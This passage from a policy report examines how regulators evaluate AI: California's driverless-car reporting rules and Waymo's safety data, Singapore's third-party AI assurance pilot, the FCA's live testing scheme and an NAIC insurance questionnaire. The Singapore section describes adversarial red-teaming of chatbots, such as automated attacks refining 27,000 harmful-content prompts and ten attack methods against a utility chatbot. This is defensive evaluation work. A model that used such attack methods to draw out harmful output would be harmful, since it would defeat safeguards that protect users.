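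The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But a regulator that publishes a number for every company each year can expect people to compare the companies.

Another limitation for licensing was that the measure did not apply to driving under a deployment permit, so a company's miles left the reports once it moved into commercial service. Total test mileage was about 9.1 million in the year to November 2023, according to The Robot Report. It fell to a little over 4 million the next year, according to the title of California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, and then rose back above 9 million. These totals were therefore a poor measure of driverless traffic.

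### What replaced the count

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in new rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Its explanation relies on industry comments arguing that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and have less to do with safety than other measures. The companies had an interest in the outcome, but academics and independent analysts had made similar criticisms for years.

The new reports cover the following events.

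| Event | What the company reports | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system driving reliably | The company judges what was a malfunction |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops performing the driving task | A car can be dangerous while moving |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | Covers only roads with limits of 35 mph or more |

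Companies must also report crashes and miles travelled. The rules allow police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, which gives the DMV some evidence that does not come from the company.

The hard-braking measure is the clearest improvement, because the car's instruments can detect when braking passes the threshold and a test driver's caution does not affect the result. The immobilisation count addresses San Francisco's complaints from 2023. It would also apply to events such as the power cut of 20 December 2025, which caused Waymo cars to stop in the city and which Tesla (2026) cited in comments to the CPUC. The system-failure report brings back some of the old ambiguity, since someone has to decide why the driver took over.

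The DMV can now check whether the numbers companies report predict crashes, as it could have done with disengagements. It will have monthly reports in a standard format that include miles driven. If companies with more hard braking per mile do not go on to have more crashes, the DMV should drop that measure as well. Finding out will take years because only a handful of companies run driverless cars.

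### Driverless cars against human drivers

The best evidence on crash rates comes from outside the permit system and covers only Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo. They divided the company's crashes reported to NHTSA by its driverless mileage and compared the resulting rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80 per cent lower for crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent lower for crashes reported to the police.

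The second comparison covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where 96 per cent fewer crashes involved a reported injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). For crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, the reduction was 85 per cent, but the interval ran from 39 to 99. Such crashes are rare, so the size of the reduction remained very uncertain even after 56.7 million miles.

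Insurance claims provide a partial check, because claimants and insurers decide what goes into the data. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers in the same postcodes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 88 per cent in property damage claims and 92 per cent in bodily injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent against newer cars with modern driver assistance, so the advantage did not come simply from using newer cars.

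The injury figure is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. A standard calculation for rare events that treats the 26 as exact puts the reduction between about 72 and 99 per cent. For property damage, there were nine claims against an expected 78, and the same calculation puts the reduction between about 78 and 95 per cent.

The human crash rate used as a benchmark is harder to measure than Waymo's own rate. Many people never report minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look better. The uncertainty is smaller for serious crashes and insurance claims, and those results also favour Waymo by a wide margin. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they have worked, but it doesn't apply to other companies. Cruise announced in 2023 that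 its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions than its human benchmark over their first million driverless miles, and it lost its permits a few months later.

### Could the permit data have shown this?

The new rules require a company to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is a sensible minimum of experience, but it provides almost no evidence about crash rates.

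*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. At that rate, an average driver would expect about 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles and would have about a 90 per cent chance of having none. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 59 per cent chance of having no crashes over the same distance.

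To be 95 per cent confident that a car is at least as safe as a human driver by this measure, the DMV would need about 1.4 million miles without a crash. Deaths happen a little more than once per 100 million miles in the United States, so the same confidence about deaths would require around 250 million miles without one. Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, counting every city where it operates.

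Pooling the companies' data gets around the shortage of miles but creates other problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides the number of incidents from a public database by the 23.4 million autonomous miles in the DMV's data from December 2020 to November 2024. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles, which looks a little better than the human rate. But the database includes near misses, software faults and incidents in other states, while the miles were all driven in California. The rate appeared to fall over time, but by too little to rule out chance. The DMV also could not have used a pooled average to judge whether Cruise was as safe as Waymo.

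Most early test miles were also driven with a safety driver on board, who prevents some of the crashes the regulator wants to count. For the permit data to support a comparison with human drivers, the DMV would have had to require each company to report crashes and mileage for its commercial driverless service, then wait for tens of millions of miles to accumulate. To decide whether a company can run 30 cars at night, the DMV has to use other evidence, such as staged tests and a review of the company's engineering.

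### The rules and the fleets in late 2026

California's April 2026 rules require a company applying for a deployment permit to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars are safe in the conditions where they will drive. The description must cover hardware and software faults, the use of AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The DMV may consult outside experts on it, which allows for some third-party evaluation. That evaluation would be limited because companies have to describe their evidence but do not have to submit all of it.

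The DMV also dropped a proposal to require companies to update the safety case within ten business days of a material change. Companies had said that it was unclear which changes were material and that reporting them would be a burden. The DMV can still ask for an update, and some changes, such as a new operating area, require a new application, with at least 25,000 more test miles for ordinary cars. But a major software update within the approved area may not lead to a new review of the safety case unless the DMV asks for one.

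The rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, location, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending it completely. Heavy trucks can now enter the scheme, with 500,000 miles required at each testing stage. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules do not change the CPUC's separate requirements.

The DMV's lists from October and November, published by California DMV (2026), show how many companies have reached each level:

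| DMV permit | Companies |
|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 26 |
| Driverless testing | 6 |
| Deployment | 4 (Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo, Zoox) |

Tesla's robotaxi company appears only on the first list. The approved conditions vary widely. Mercedes-Benz may use its system on certain freeways and highways in daylight at up to 40 mph, while Nuro may operate at any hour in two counties at 25 to 35 mph.

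The CPUC's free-ride pilots also continue, more than eight years after they began, and have in practice become a permanent lower grade of licence. Staff can exempt a pilot from the ordinary carrier rules for 24 months, but Baker observes in his September 2026 proposal that companies often stay in the pilots longer than that. He proposes letting the exemptions last as long as the permit.

Waymo is by far the largest operator, with more than half a million trips a week across all its markets. In August 2026 the CPUC cleared it to expand to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The DMV had approved the same areas the year before.

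In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The ban took effect on 11 November, and the DMV told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety".

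Waymo said that the US 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash rate, however dangerous they were for the construction workers. The DMV's new measures could also fail to record them. A car that drives smoothly through a closure is neither stuck nor braking hard, and there is no test driver to take over, though a police officer who sees it can issue a notice.

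The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The earlier fix got the cars back on the freeway, but it lasted little more than three months. A more convincing test would put the cars through many closures with different layouts, on a test track or with a safety driver, before any returned to the freeway without a driver.

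## Outside testing of live AI applications in Singapore and in UK finance

California's regulators depend mostly on what driverless-car companies tell them about their own cars. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot in which specialist firms tested AI applications that other organisations had built or put to use. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, started a looser scheme that autumn. No licence depended on either scheme, which probably made companies more willing to let outsiders examine their applications. It also meant no regulator had to decide whether an application was good enough to use.

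### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

The AI Verify Foundation ran Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot with its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), companies signed up in February 2025, testers worked in March and April, and the organisers compiled the lessons in May.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists 17 deployers and 16 testing firms. Some deployers and testers arrived as pairs, and the Foundation matched the others. Two applications had two testers each, and one testing firm only gave advice. Five of the listed deployers were actually developers that intended to supply their applications to other businesses. The applications ranged from a bank's email drafter to a tool for screening job candidates. Sixteen were already in use, though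 seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Five served the public, and the rest served staff.

The pilot covered only third-party testing of how applications behaved and excluded checks on whether companies followed the right procedures. IMDA and the Foundation wanted to know how companies chose which risks to test, how testers built the tests and what obstacles they met. They did not ask to see the test results.

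### Why test the application instead of the model

An AI application consists of a model and whatever a company builds around it, such as instructions, a document search, filters and links to other software. An airport chatbot with an excellent model can still tell a traveller the wrong closing time for a lounge if its search fetches an old page. The surrounding parts can also help, as when a filter blocks a request for dangerous instructions that the model alone would have answered.

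*How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a paper from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives a similar reason for distrusting leaderboards. It warns that a model with high scores may fail once a company adds its own data or safeguards, or once conversations get longer. How much error is acceptable also depends on the setting, since an invented fact does more damage in a hospital than on an internal helpdesk.

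One pair in the pilot, the systems integrator Fourtitude and the testing firm AIDX Tech, tested both an application and its underlying model. Fourtitude had built a customer service chatbot for utilities and public bodies in Malaysia, and worried that a model trained abroad might give offensive answers about race or religion. It wrote 68 test prompts on sensitive topics, and AIDX applied ten attack methods to them to produce 680 adversarial prompts. AIDX then gave the same prompts to the chatbot and the model. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) reports that the chatbot, with its safeguards, did better than the model alone, but it shows the results only in a disguised chart, so readers cannot tell by how much.

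The drawback of testing applications is that it takes a lot of work. A test of one popular model can inform thousands of companies that use it, while a test of Fourtitude's chatbot applies to one version of one product. A regulator that required everyone to have their applications tested would need far more testers.

### A hospital's summaries

Changi General Hospital had built an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports for doctors and uses a US guideline to recommend when the patient should have the next examination. The hospital wanted to expand the application's use without having someone check every summary by hand, so it needed an automatic test it could trust. It already had an off-the-shelf score for summary accuracy, but such scores may weight every fact equally, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps can still score high.

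SoftServe, a consulting company, helped the hospital build a more detailed test, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes:

1. Specialists recorded the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports.
2. The application listed eight key facts from each report, such as the number and size of polyps, and a script compared them with the specialists' answers.
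3. The testers compared the application's recommendation with the specialists' recommendation.
4. Another script applied the guideline to the facts the application had listed, to check that its recommendation followed from them.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, but they disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose the guideline calls for an early repeat examination if a patient has one large polyp or several small ones. A patient has both, and the application misreads the size of the large one. The recommendation is still correct because of the small polyps. The next patient has only a large polyp, and the same mistake delays the examination. A test that checked only recommendations would have missed the mistake in the first case, so it would have given no warning of the delay in the second.

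The exercise also revealed faults in the test. The script that applied the guideline did not cover some unusual cases, so a mismatch could be the script's error. The hospital had also slightly changed the application's instructions to make it list the facts in a fixed format, so the testers did not examine exactly the original version.

The sample of 100 reports was also small. Even if the application had made no mistakes, its true error rate could have been as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 reports and no mistakes, that limit would fall to 0.3 per cent. The case study says that 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports, and suggests using 1,000 in a later test. The work took around 30 hours.

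### An airport chatbot

Two testers examined AskMax, the chatbot on Changi Airport's website and app. One of them, the Paris firm PRISM Eval, used software to try to provoke harmful replies. The software sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts on six subjects, including hate, violence and illegal activities, and refined its attacks as it went. An AI model scored each reply from -2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

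PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it needed to get a bad reply. The airport could not tell from that figure whether AskMax had passed, because there is no accepted threshold for public chatbots. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) reports that the participants relied instead on internal expectations of quality. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with bare models, but acknowledged that a chatbot with its own document search differs considerably from them. PRISM Eval's software was also designed largely for testing models.

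The second tester, Guardrails AI of San Francisco, simulated more ordinary travellers in about 100 conversations on each topic. It looked for invented facts, toxic language and over-refusal, which means declining questions the chatbot has the information to answer. Checking for over-refusal was useful because a chatbot that refused everything would have had a perfect score on PRISM Eval's test.

Guardrails AI checked for invented facts using a model that split each reply into separate claims and searched for each one in the airport's knowledge base. This could show whether AskMax contradicted the airport's information, but not whether that information was out of date. Guardrails AI also used the same knowledge base to write the simulated conversations, so the test was likely to miss questions that the knowledge base didn't cover.

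Halfway through, the team changed its priorities after noticing recurring patterns in the conversations. Adapting the test this way is sensible for finding faults, but a regulator couldn't use it to compare two chatbots, because each would face a different test.

### A money-laundering assistant

FinMate, from the software company Tookitaki, writes up alerts about possible money laundering and answers investigators' questions. The testing firm Resaro checked 400 of its write-ups and sent it 300 queries, including some it should refuse, such as requests for another customer's personal data. A quarter of the write-ups were based on data with deliberate errors, such as negative ages.

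Resaro measured precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall, the share of required facts that are stated correctly. If an alert requires ten facts and the write-up gives eight, six of them correct, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. An application can raise its precision by stating fewer facts, so a tester needs both figures. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) does not report these figures for the application.

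Extracting the facts from FinMate's replies was difficult because they had no consistent structure, so Resaro had to write its own code to read them. If that code misread a correct reply, the test would record an error FinMate had not made. The test used only synthetic data, because no client data were available, and ran in Tookitaki's own systems. It was further from real use than the hospital's test on past patients.

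The case study reports that Resaro spent about 120 hours and Tookitaki about 30. Computing cost about 290 Singapore dollars, a figure kept down by free access to a model. Labour was also the main cost across the pilot. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds.

### When an AI model marks the answers

Almost every tester in the pilot used a large language model as a judge because marking by hand would take too long. At one minute each, AskMax's 27,000 adversarial exchanges would take a person 450 hours. The tester gives the judge a question, the application's reply and a marking instruction, sometimes with a correct answer or a few examples. The judge returns a score or a verdict.

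A judge can assess qualities that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a tone is appropriate, and it doesn't get tired. But it may be hard to tell why it gave a particular mark. In a guest article in the main report, Leigh Bates of the accountancy firm PwC adds that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, though PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

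The marking instruction can be ambiguous. Many testers measure "faithfulness", for instance, which can mean either that the source supports the reply or only that the source does not contradict it. If AskMax says a lounge has showers and the knowledge base doesn't mention them, the reply fails on the first meaning and passes on the second. Two testers could therefore report quite different faithfulness scores for the same chatbot.

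Testers usually calibrate an AI judge. People mark a sample of replies, compare their marks with the judge's, and rewrite its instruction until the two mostly agree. Guardrails AI did three or four rounds of this for AskMax, and people then reviewed a sample from each topic. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), about an insurer's chatbot, calls AI judges viable but unreliable without additional safeguards and recommends statistical checks.

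A judge can agree with human markers on most replies and still miss many of the harmful ones, because harmful replies are usually rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge catches 15 of them but wrongly flags 49 harmless ones. It agrees with the markers 94.6 per cent of the time, yet it misses a quarter of the harmful replies and reports a failure rate of 6.4 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. A judge that passed every reply would agree with the markers 98 per cent of the time and catch no harmful replies. A regulator should ask separately how many harmful replies the judge missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

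Which replies people review also matters. In the Fourtitude test, experts looked only at high-risk replies with low safety scores. They could correct the judge when it was too strict, but they would not see harmful replies that it had marked as safe. To find those, they would also have needed to review a random sample of the replies that passed.

### Measurements and opinions

The main report's advice rests on evidence of very different kinds.

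| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The risks worth testing depend on the setting | Deployers' own choices of what to test |
| Realistic test data are scarce | 13 of 17 participants named this as a challenge |
| People must check AI judges | Testers' accounts of how they worked |
| Test intermediate steps as well as final outputs | Comparisons in the hospital test, without published counts |

The hospital result comes closest to a measurement, because it compares two ways of scoring the same reports. But it doesn't show how often a right recommendation was based on a wrong fact, and a regulator would draw a different lesson from two such cases than from twenty. The advice on judges is plausible, but the main report gives no error rates for any judge before or after people calibrated it.

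The finding about data is a count of companies' opinions, but it is fairly informative because the companies had just tried to find the data. Hospitals and banks hold plenty of records, but often cannot share them or need experts to label them first. Synthetic data avoid the privacy problem, but someone has to imagine the unusual cases.

Testing firms also had an interest in some of the advice, because they sell the methods it recommends. Another guest article, by Guardrails AI's co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin, argues for large-scale simulation. He writes that it takes approximately 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence. But 10,000 random prompts would give only a 63 per cent chance of meeting such a failure at least once, and 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases.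 With 300 cases, a tester would probably miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies.

### Starter Kit and Sandbox

In May 2025 IMDA opened a consultation on a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. IMDA said the kit would generalise the pilot's main insights and advice from other practitioners. The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack.

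The later version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, covers five risks. Testing moves from an application's outputs to its components, in line with the pilot's advice about intermediate steps. The kit also gives guidance on how much testing is needed and which scores are good enough, a question the AskMax testers could not answer by citing an outside standard.

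On 7 July 2025 IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which companies can join when they are ready. It mainly connects companies that have AI applications with firms that can test them. The OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) says the sandbox also aims to inform testing standards and support a market for AI assurance. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 new cases, including a chatbot for children, a legal search tool and an AI agent that helps with hiring.

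Pilot participants had asked for standards that would make results reliable from one tester to the next, and for accreditation of testers. The cases so far don't measure that reliability. AskMax had two testers, but they used different methods on mostly different risks. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS returned for the Sandbox with new testers, but also with new projects, so their second round is little evidence of how reliable the first was. The AI Verify Foundation still describes testing standards for these applications as "(eventual)".

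### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA's scheme extends testing to real customers. The regulator published its proposal in April 2025 and received 67 responses, 15 from firms it regulates and 52 from others, including consultancies, AI companies and universities. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports broad support. Many firms said their AI projects had stalled after promising prototypes, partly because nobody was sure what the regulator would accept. Respondents asked whether 90 per cent accuracy was enough or they needed 95, and whether a system had to match a human or do much better.

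Some respondents wanted the FCA to publish benchmarks of how similar systems perform. Others asked for a safe harbour that would give firms some regulatory reassurance if they disclosed their failures, and for live testing to be kept separate from the FCA's ordinary supervision. A bank has little reason to volunteer bad results if the same regulator might use them against it. The scheme's later terms of reference contain no safe harbour.

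Seven participants joined the first cohort in October 2025, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander. According to the FCA (2025), their projects included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints. The FCA (2026) named eight participants in the second cohort the following April, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Some are testing AI agents that make payments, and others are testing systems that check customers' identities. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both cohorts, so the scheme has 14 different participants.

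The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides the work into three phases. Suppose a bank has an assistant that advises customers in debt.

- **Discovery:** The bank, the FCA and its technical partner, a London firm called Advai, discuss how the assistant works and what could go wrong. It might, for example, suggest repayments that a customer cannot afford.
- **Framework validation:** They examine whether the bank's tests, safeguards and monitoring would reveal unaffordable advice.
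- **Testing and evaluation:** The bank runs the assistant with real customers and monitors it against the agreed measures. The parties then assess the findings together.

The bank does the testing in the third phase, so this is not third-party evaluation in the strict sense. Advai supplies technical expertise and helps review the bank's approach. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements, use FCA laptops and can see everything that firms give the regulator. The FCA says the scheme does not cover auditing or technical certification. The regulator may offer a participant individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement, but it expects firms to already hold any permissions they need.

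Like the Singapore organisers, the FCA wants to assess more than the model. In *AI Live Testing*, a post on the FCA's website, Towers (2026) argues that an AI system's risks and benefits can be understood only in the context of a particular use. He counts the firm's governance and the role of human staff as part of the system, which the Singapore pilot's technical tests did not cover.

By early December 2026 the FCA had not published an evaluation. It first promised a report at the end of a process of about 12 months, then in late 2026, and now plans one for the first quarter of 2027. It also promised a separate report on good and poor practice in 2026, for which it was still collecting examples in June, according to FOW (2026).

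Any lessons from this testing are more likely to shape guidance than lead to new rules. The FCA has said it will avoid additional regulations for AI and rely on existing frameworks. In July 2026 it published an independent review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how its rules on senior managers and on duties to consumers apply to autonomous AI, without changing those rules.

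### What each scheme could learn

| | Singapore pilot | FCA AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of participants | Companies volunteered; some brought their own tester | An FCA panel chose from applicants |
| Who ran the tests | An outside firm | The participant, with the FCA and Advai reviewing |
| Payment | Staff hours and some computing costs published, but no testers' fees | The FCA provides Advai's support; its terms mention no charge |
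| Published by early December 2026 | Main report and 17 case studies, with few results | Terms, participants and broad uses, but no findings |

The Singapore organisers could see how long the work took, where the data ran short and which tools testers chose. But they had agreed not to look at the results, so they could not find out which tests revealed the most serious faults. They also had no later record of harm to compare with the scores.

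The FCA could compare firms' test results from before release with what happens to customers afterwards. If a bank's tests found errors in 2 per cent of answers and live monitoring found them in 8 per cent, the regulator would know that the tests had missed something. Each cohort runs for about six months, which should be long enough to find common errors but not rare ones. The forthcoming evaluation will be much more useful if it includes this comparison.

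A tester's financial interests affect how far outsiders can trust its results. A testing firm that hopes to win a company's business has a reason not to embarrass it, and the Singapore pilot introduced testers to potential clients. In the UK scheme, Advai works for the regulator, the FCA, which reduces the problem, although Advai also sells AI testing. Advai had also tested a fact-checking service in the Singapore pilot and responded to the FCA's consultation.

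### Do volunteers flatter the method?

Companies with weak applications are unlikely to invite outsiders to test them. Companies that do join may also hope for a good reference. Unique, a software supplier whose investment assistant took part in Singapore, describes the pilot in its product documentation, under the title *AI Verify Foundation*. If only good applications take part, the organisers, like the housing regulator, have no bad ones to try the test on.

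The FCA's selection rules could make this worse. Applicants need a well-developed system, some earlier testing and a willingness to share their findings. The panel tries to include large and small firms from across the market, but that doesn't bring in badly run projects. The FCA may also reconsider a firm's place if its project proves immature or fails to progress. The FCA should report how many firms dropped out and why, because an evaluation of only those that finished would make the method look better than it was.

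Testing is also easier with volunteers than it would be under a compulsory rule. The companies in Singapore helped testers connect to their systems and made experts available. A reluctant company might take weeks to do either, so the pilot's figure of 50 to 100 hours probably underestimates the time compulsory testing would take.

Some findings hold despite this selection. If 13 of 17 willing participants struggled to find suitable test data, unwilling ones would probably struggle at least as much. The hospital's discovery also holds, because even one application that reaches the right recommendation from a wrong fact shows that checking only the recommendation can miss a fault.

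If organisers have too few bad applications to test, they can create some. AIDX did something similar when it ran its attacks on Fourtitude's underlying model without the chatbot's safeguards. A useful test should give the unprotected version a worse score. For a stricter check, organisers would plant known faults, such as an outdated document or a disabled filter, in some copies of an application and give testers both the faulty and the sound copies without telling them which were which. The organisers could then count how many of the planted faults each tester found and how many faults it reported in the sound copies.

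## US insurance regulators' trial of an AI examination tool

Unlike the testers in Singapore, who began with an application a company had already chosen, insurance examiners often have to begin by finding out which AI systems a company has. In 2026, twelve US states tried out a questionnaire for this purpose, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write shared guidance. The states were testing their own tool, and no insurer needed a good result to stay in business.

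### From a bulletin to a questionnaire

States regulate insurance in the US, and their insurance departments examine companies in two main ways. In a financial examination, staff check that the insurer can pay its claims by reviewing its reserves, investments and internal controls. In a market conduct examination, they check how it treats customers, for instance by sampling refused claims to see whether each refusal followed the policy and the law. Between examinations, analysts read the company's financial filings. The NAIC publishes a handbook for each of these jobs.

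In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI, a template that each state's regulator can issue in its own name. It states that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI, and that insurers should keep a written programme for using AI responsibly, including oversight of outside suppliers. About half the states had adopted it in full or in part by April 2026, according to *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026).

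The bulletin set out what insurers should have in place, but examiners still needed a common way to check. The NAIC proposed the tool in the summer of 2025. In Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, insurance lawyer Scott Kosnoff said regulators mostly wanted "to get smart about how insurers are using AI". They also had reason to learn quickly because, as Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* describes, the NAIC was considering whether to write a model law on AI in insurance, which the industry opposed.

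### What the insurer fills in

The version of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* released for comment in September 2026 has four parts, called exhibits. Suppose a home insurer buys a model that scores roof condition from aerial photographs, and its staff use the scores when deciding which policies to renew.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | The roof model |
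|---|---|---|
| A: extent of use | Counts of AI systems and models in 13 areas of business, and a list of models with their risk levels | One model with direct consumer impact, under underwriting |
| B: governance | Its AI programme, with answers on board oversight, testing, suppliers and complaints | Who tested the supplier's model, and how staff find and correct errors |
| C: high-risk models | 15 items on each model, such as its version, developer, limitations and last test date | Supplier's name, trouble with shaded roofs, date of last test |
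| D: data | Which of 25 categories of data each model uses, and where they come from | Aerial imagery, with the supplier's name |

Insurers can complete Exhibit B as a checklist or a longer narrative. In the narrative, they have to say whether a person reviews the AI's decisions and whether they cut staff when they introduced the AI.

An examiner would normally start with Exhibit A and may stop there if the insurer uses little AI or only low-risk AI. For example, an examiner who is reviewing claims and finds no relevant AI can go back to the ordinary handbook. Otherwise the examiner uses the other exhibits to judge the inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards) and plan the rest of the examination. With the roof model, the examiner might next pull 50 refused renewals and compare the scores with inspectors' reports.

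The tool has no pass mark, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* stresses that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. But Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to treat a pilot request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry", because their answers may influence what regulators examine later.

The insurer makes several of the judgements that determine how much the examiner sees. It sets its own criteria for a high-risk model and decides whether a system "augments" a decision, by suggesting an answer, or merely "supports" one, by providing information. Only systems that augment or automate decisions count as having direct consumer impact. An insurer could say that its roof-scoring model only provides information and leave it out of the column for direct consumer impact, even if staff refused to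 renew any policy with a low score.

### How the states ran the pilot

Twelve states took part in the pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. It officially started in March 2026 and was due to run until the end of September. States joined by choice. When a trade group asked whether the pilot would be mandatory, the working group's chair, Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania, replied that the NAIC has no authority to bind states (NAIC, 2025).

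Each state chose its own companies and could change or add questions. Some used the tool in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. NAIC (2026) reported that by June some states were reading answers to Exhibits A and B, and at least one had reached Exhibit C. Others were waiting for an examination to begin before sending anything. Staff from the twelve states held weekly calls and received training in data science and AI governance.

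In its June and August updates, the NAIC did not say how many insurers were participating or how states chose them, so outsiders can't tell whether the revisions draw on a dozen companies or a hundred. It does help that regulators picked the companies, whereas the Singapore and UK schemes relied on volunteers.

Each state could adapt the tool, which showed that it could fit different kinds of review but made the results hard to compare. If Iowa's insurers gave clearer answers than Florida's, the reason might be the companies, the wording or the examiners. The states also agreed not to send duplicate requests to companies in the same group. This was considerate, but the states gave up an easy test of reliability, in which two of them would separately judge an insurer's risk from the same answers and compare their conclusions.

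Whether information stays confidential depends on each state's law and on the authority under which the regulator requests it. The tool instructs regulators to cite that authority and the relevant confidentiality protections in each request.

### What insurers objected to

Industry groups criticised the drafts heavily, although the American Academy of Actuaries (2025) welcomed a consistent tool as useful to both regulators and insurers. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that Blue Cross Blue Shield companies, which provide or administer health coverage for 118 million people, wanted narrower requests. In comments that NAIC published on an earlier draft, one group suggested that a privacy working group would be a better place for the questions about data.

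Regulators respond to complaints about burden mainly by saying that few companies should receive the whole questionnaire. Insurers in the pilot often received several exhibits because the states were trying them out. In ordinary use, regulators are supposed to cut the questions down to fit the inquiry. A company can offer its existing inventory of AI systems in place of Exhibit A, and can point to answers it has already given to any state. However, regulators "may" accept earlier answers but are not required to, so an insurer that operates in 30 states could have to fill in the form more than once.

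Insurers also questioned what the tool counts as AI. NAIC reported that at the June meeting, a trade group for mutual insurers asked whether it covered predictive or rules-based models, and a regulator replied that the pilot states were still collecting comments. One borderline case is the generalised linear model (GLM), a standard statistical formula that insurers have long used for pricing. A car insurer might use one to estimate the expected cost of claims from a driver's age and annual mileage. Regulators kept GLMs in the tool on the grounds that they can also discriminate unfairly, though insurers may see little reason to treat such a familiar method like a chatbot. Exhibit A lists GLMs in separate columns, so a regulator can see when an insurer uses nothing else and decide to ask no further questions.

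I think the regulators were right about this, because a biased formula that overcharges customers harms them just as much if it is old.

The Blue Cross group also wanted regulators to respect the confidentiality terms in insurers' contracts with AI suppliers. The September version states that insurers' submissions will be protected under state law, but it has no rule for contracts that forbid insurers to disclose how a supplier's model works. Examiners are likely to face this problem often because Exhibits C and D require details of purchased models and data.

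### Material to whom?

Companies complained that the tool did not make clear which systems were material, meaning important enough to report. The September version uses the definition in the financial examiners' handbook, which sets materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner would see the insurer's financial position differently. The regulator can set the threshold or let the company use its own, provided the company discloses and explains it.

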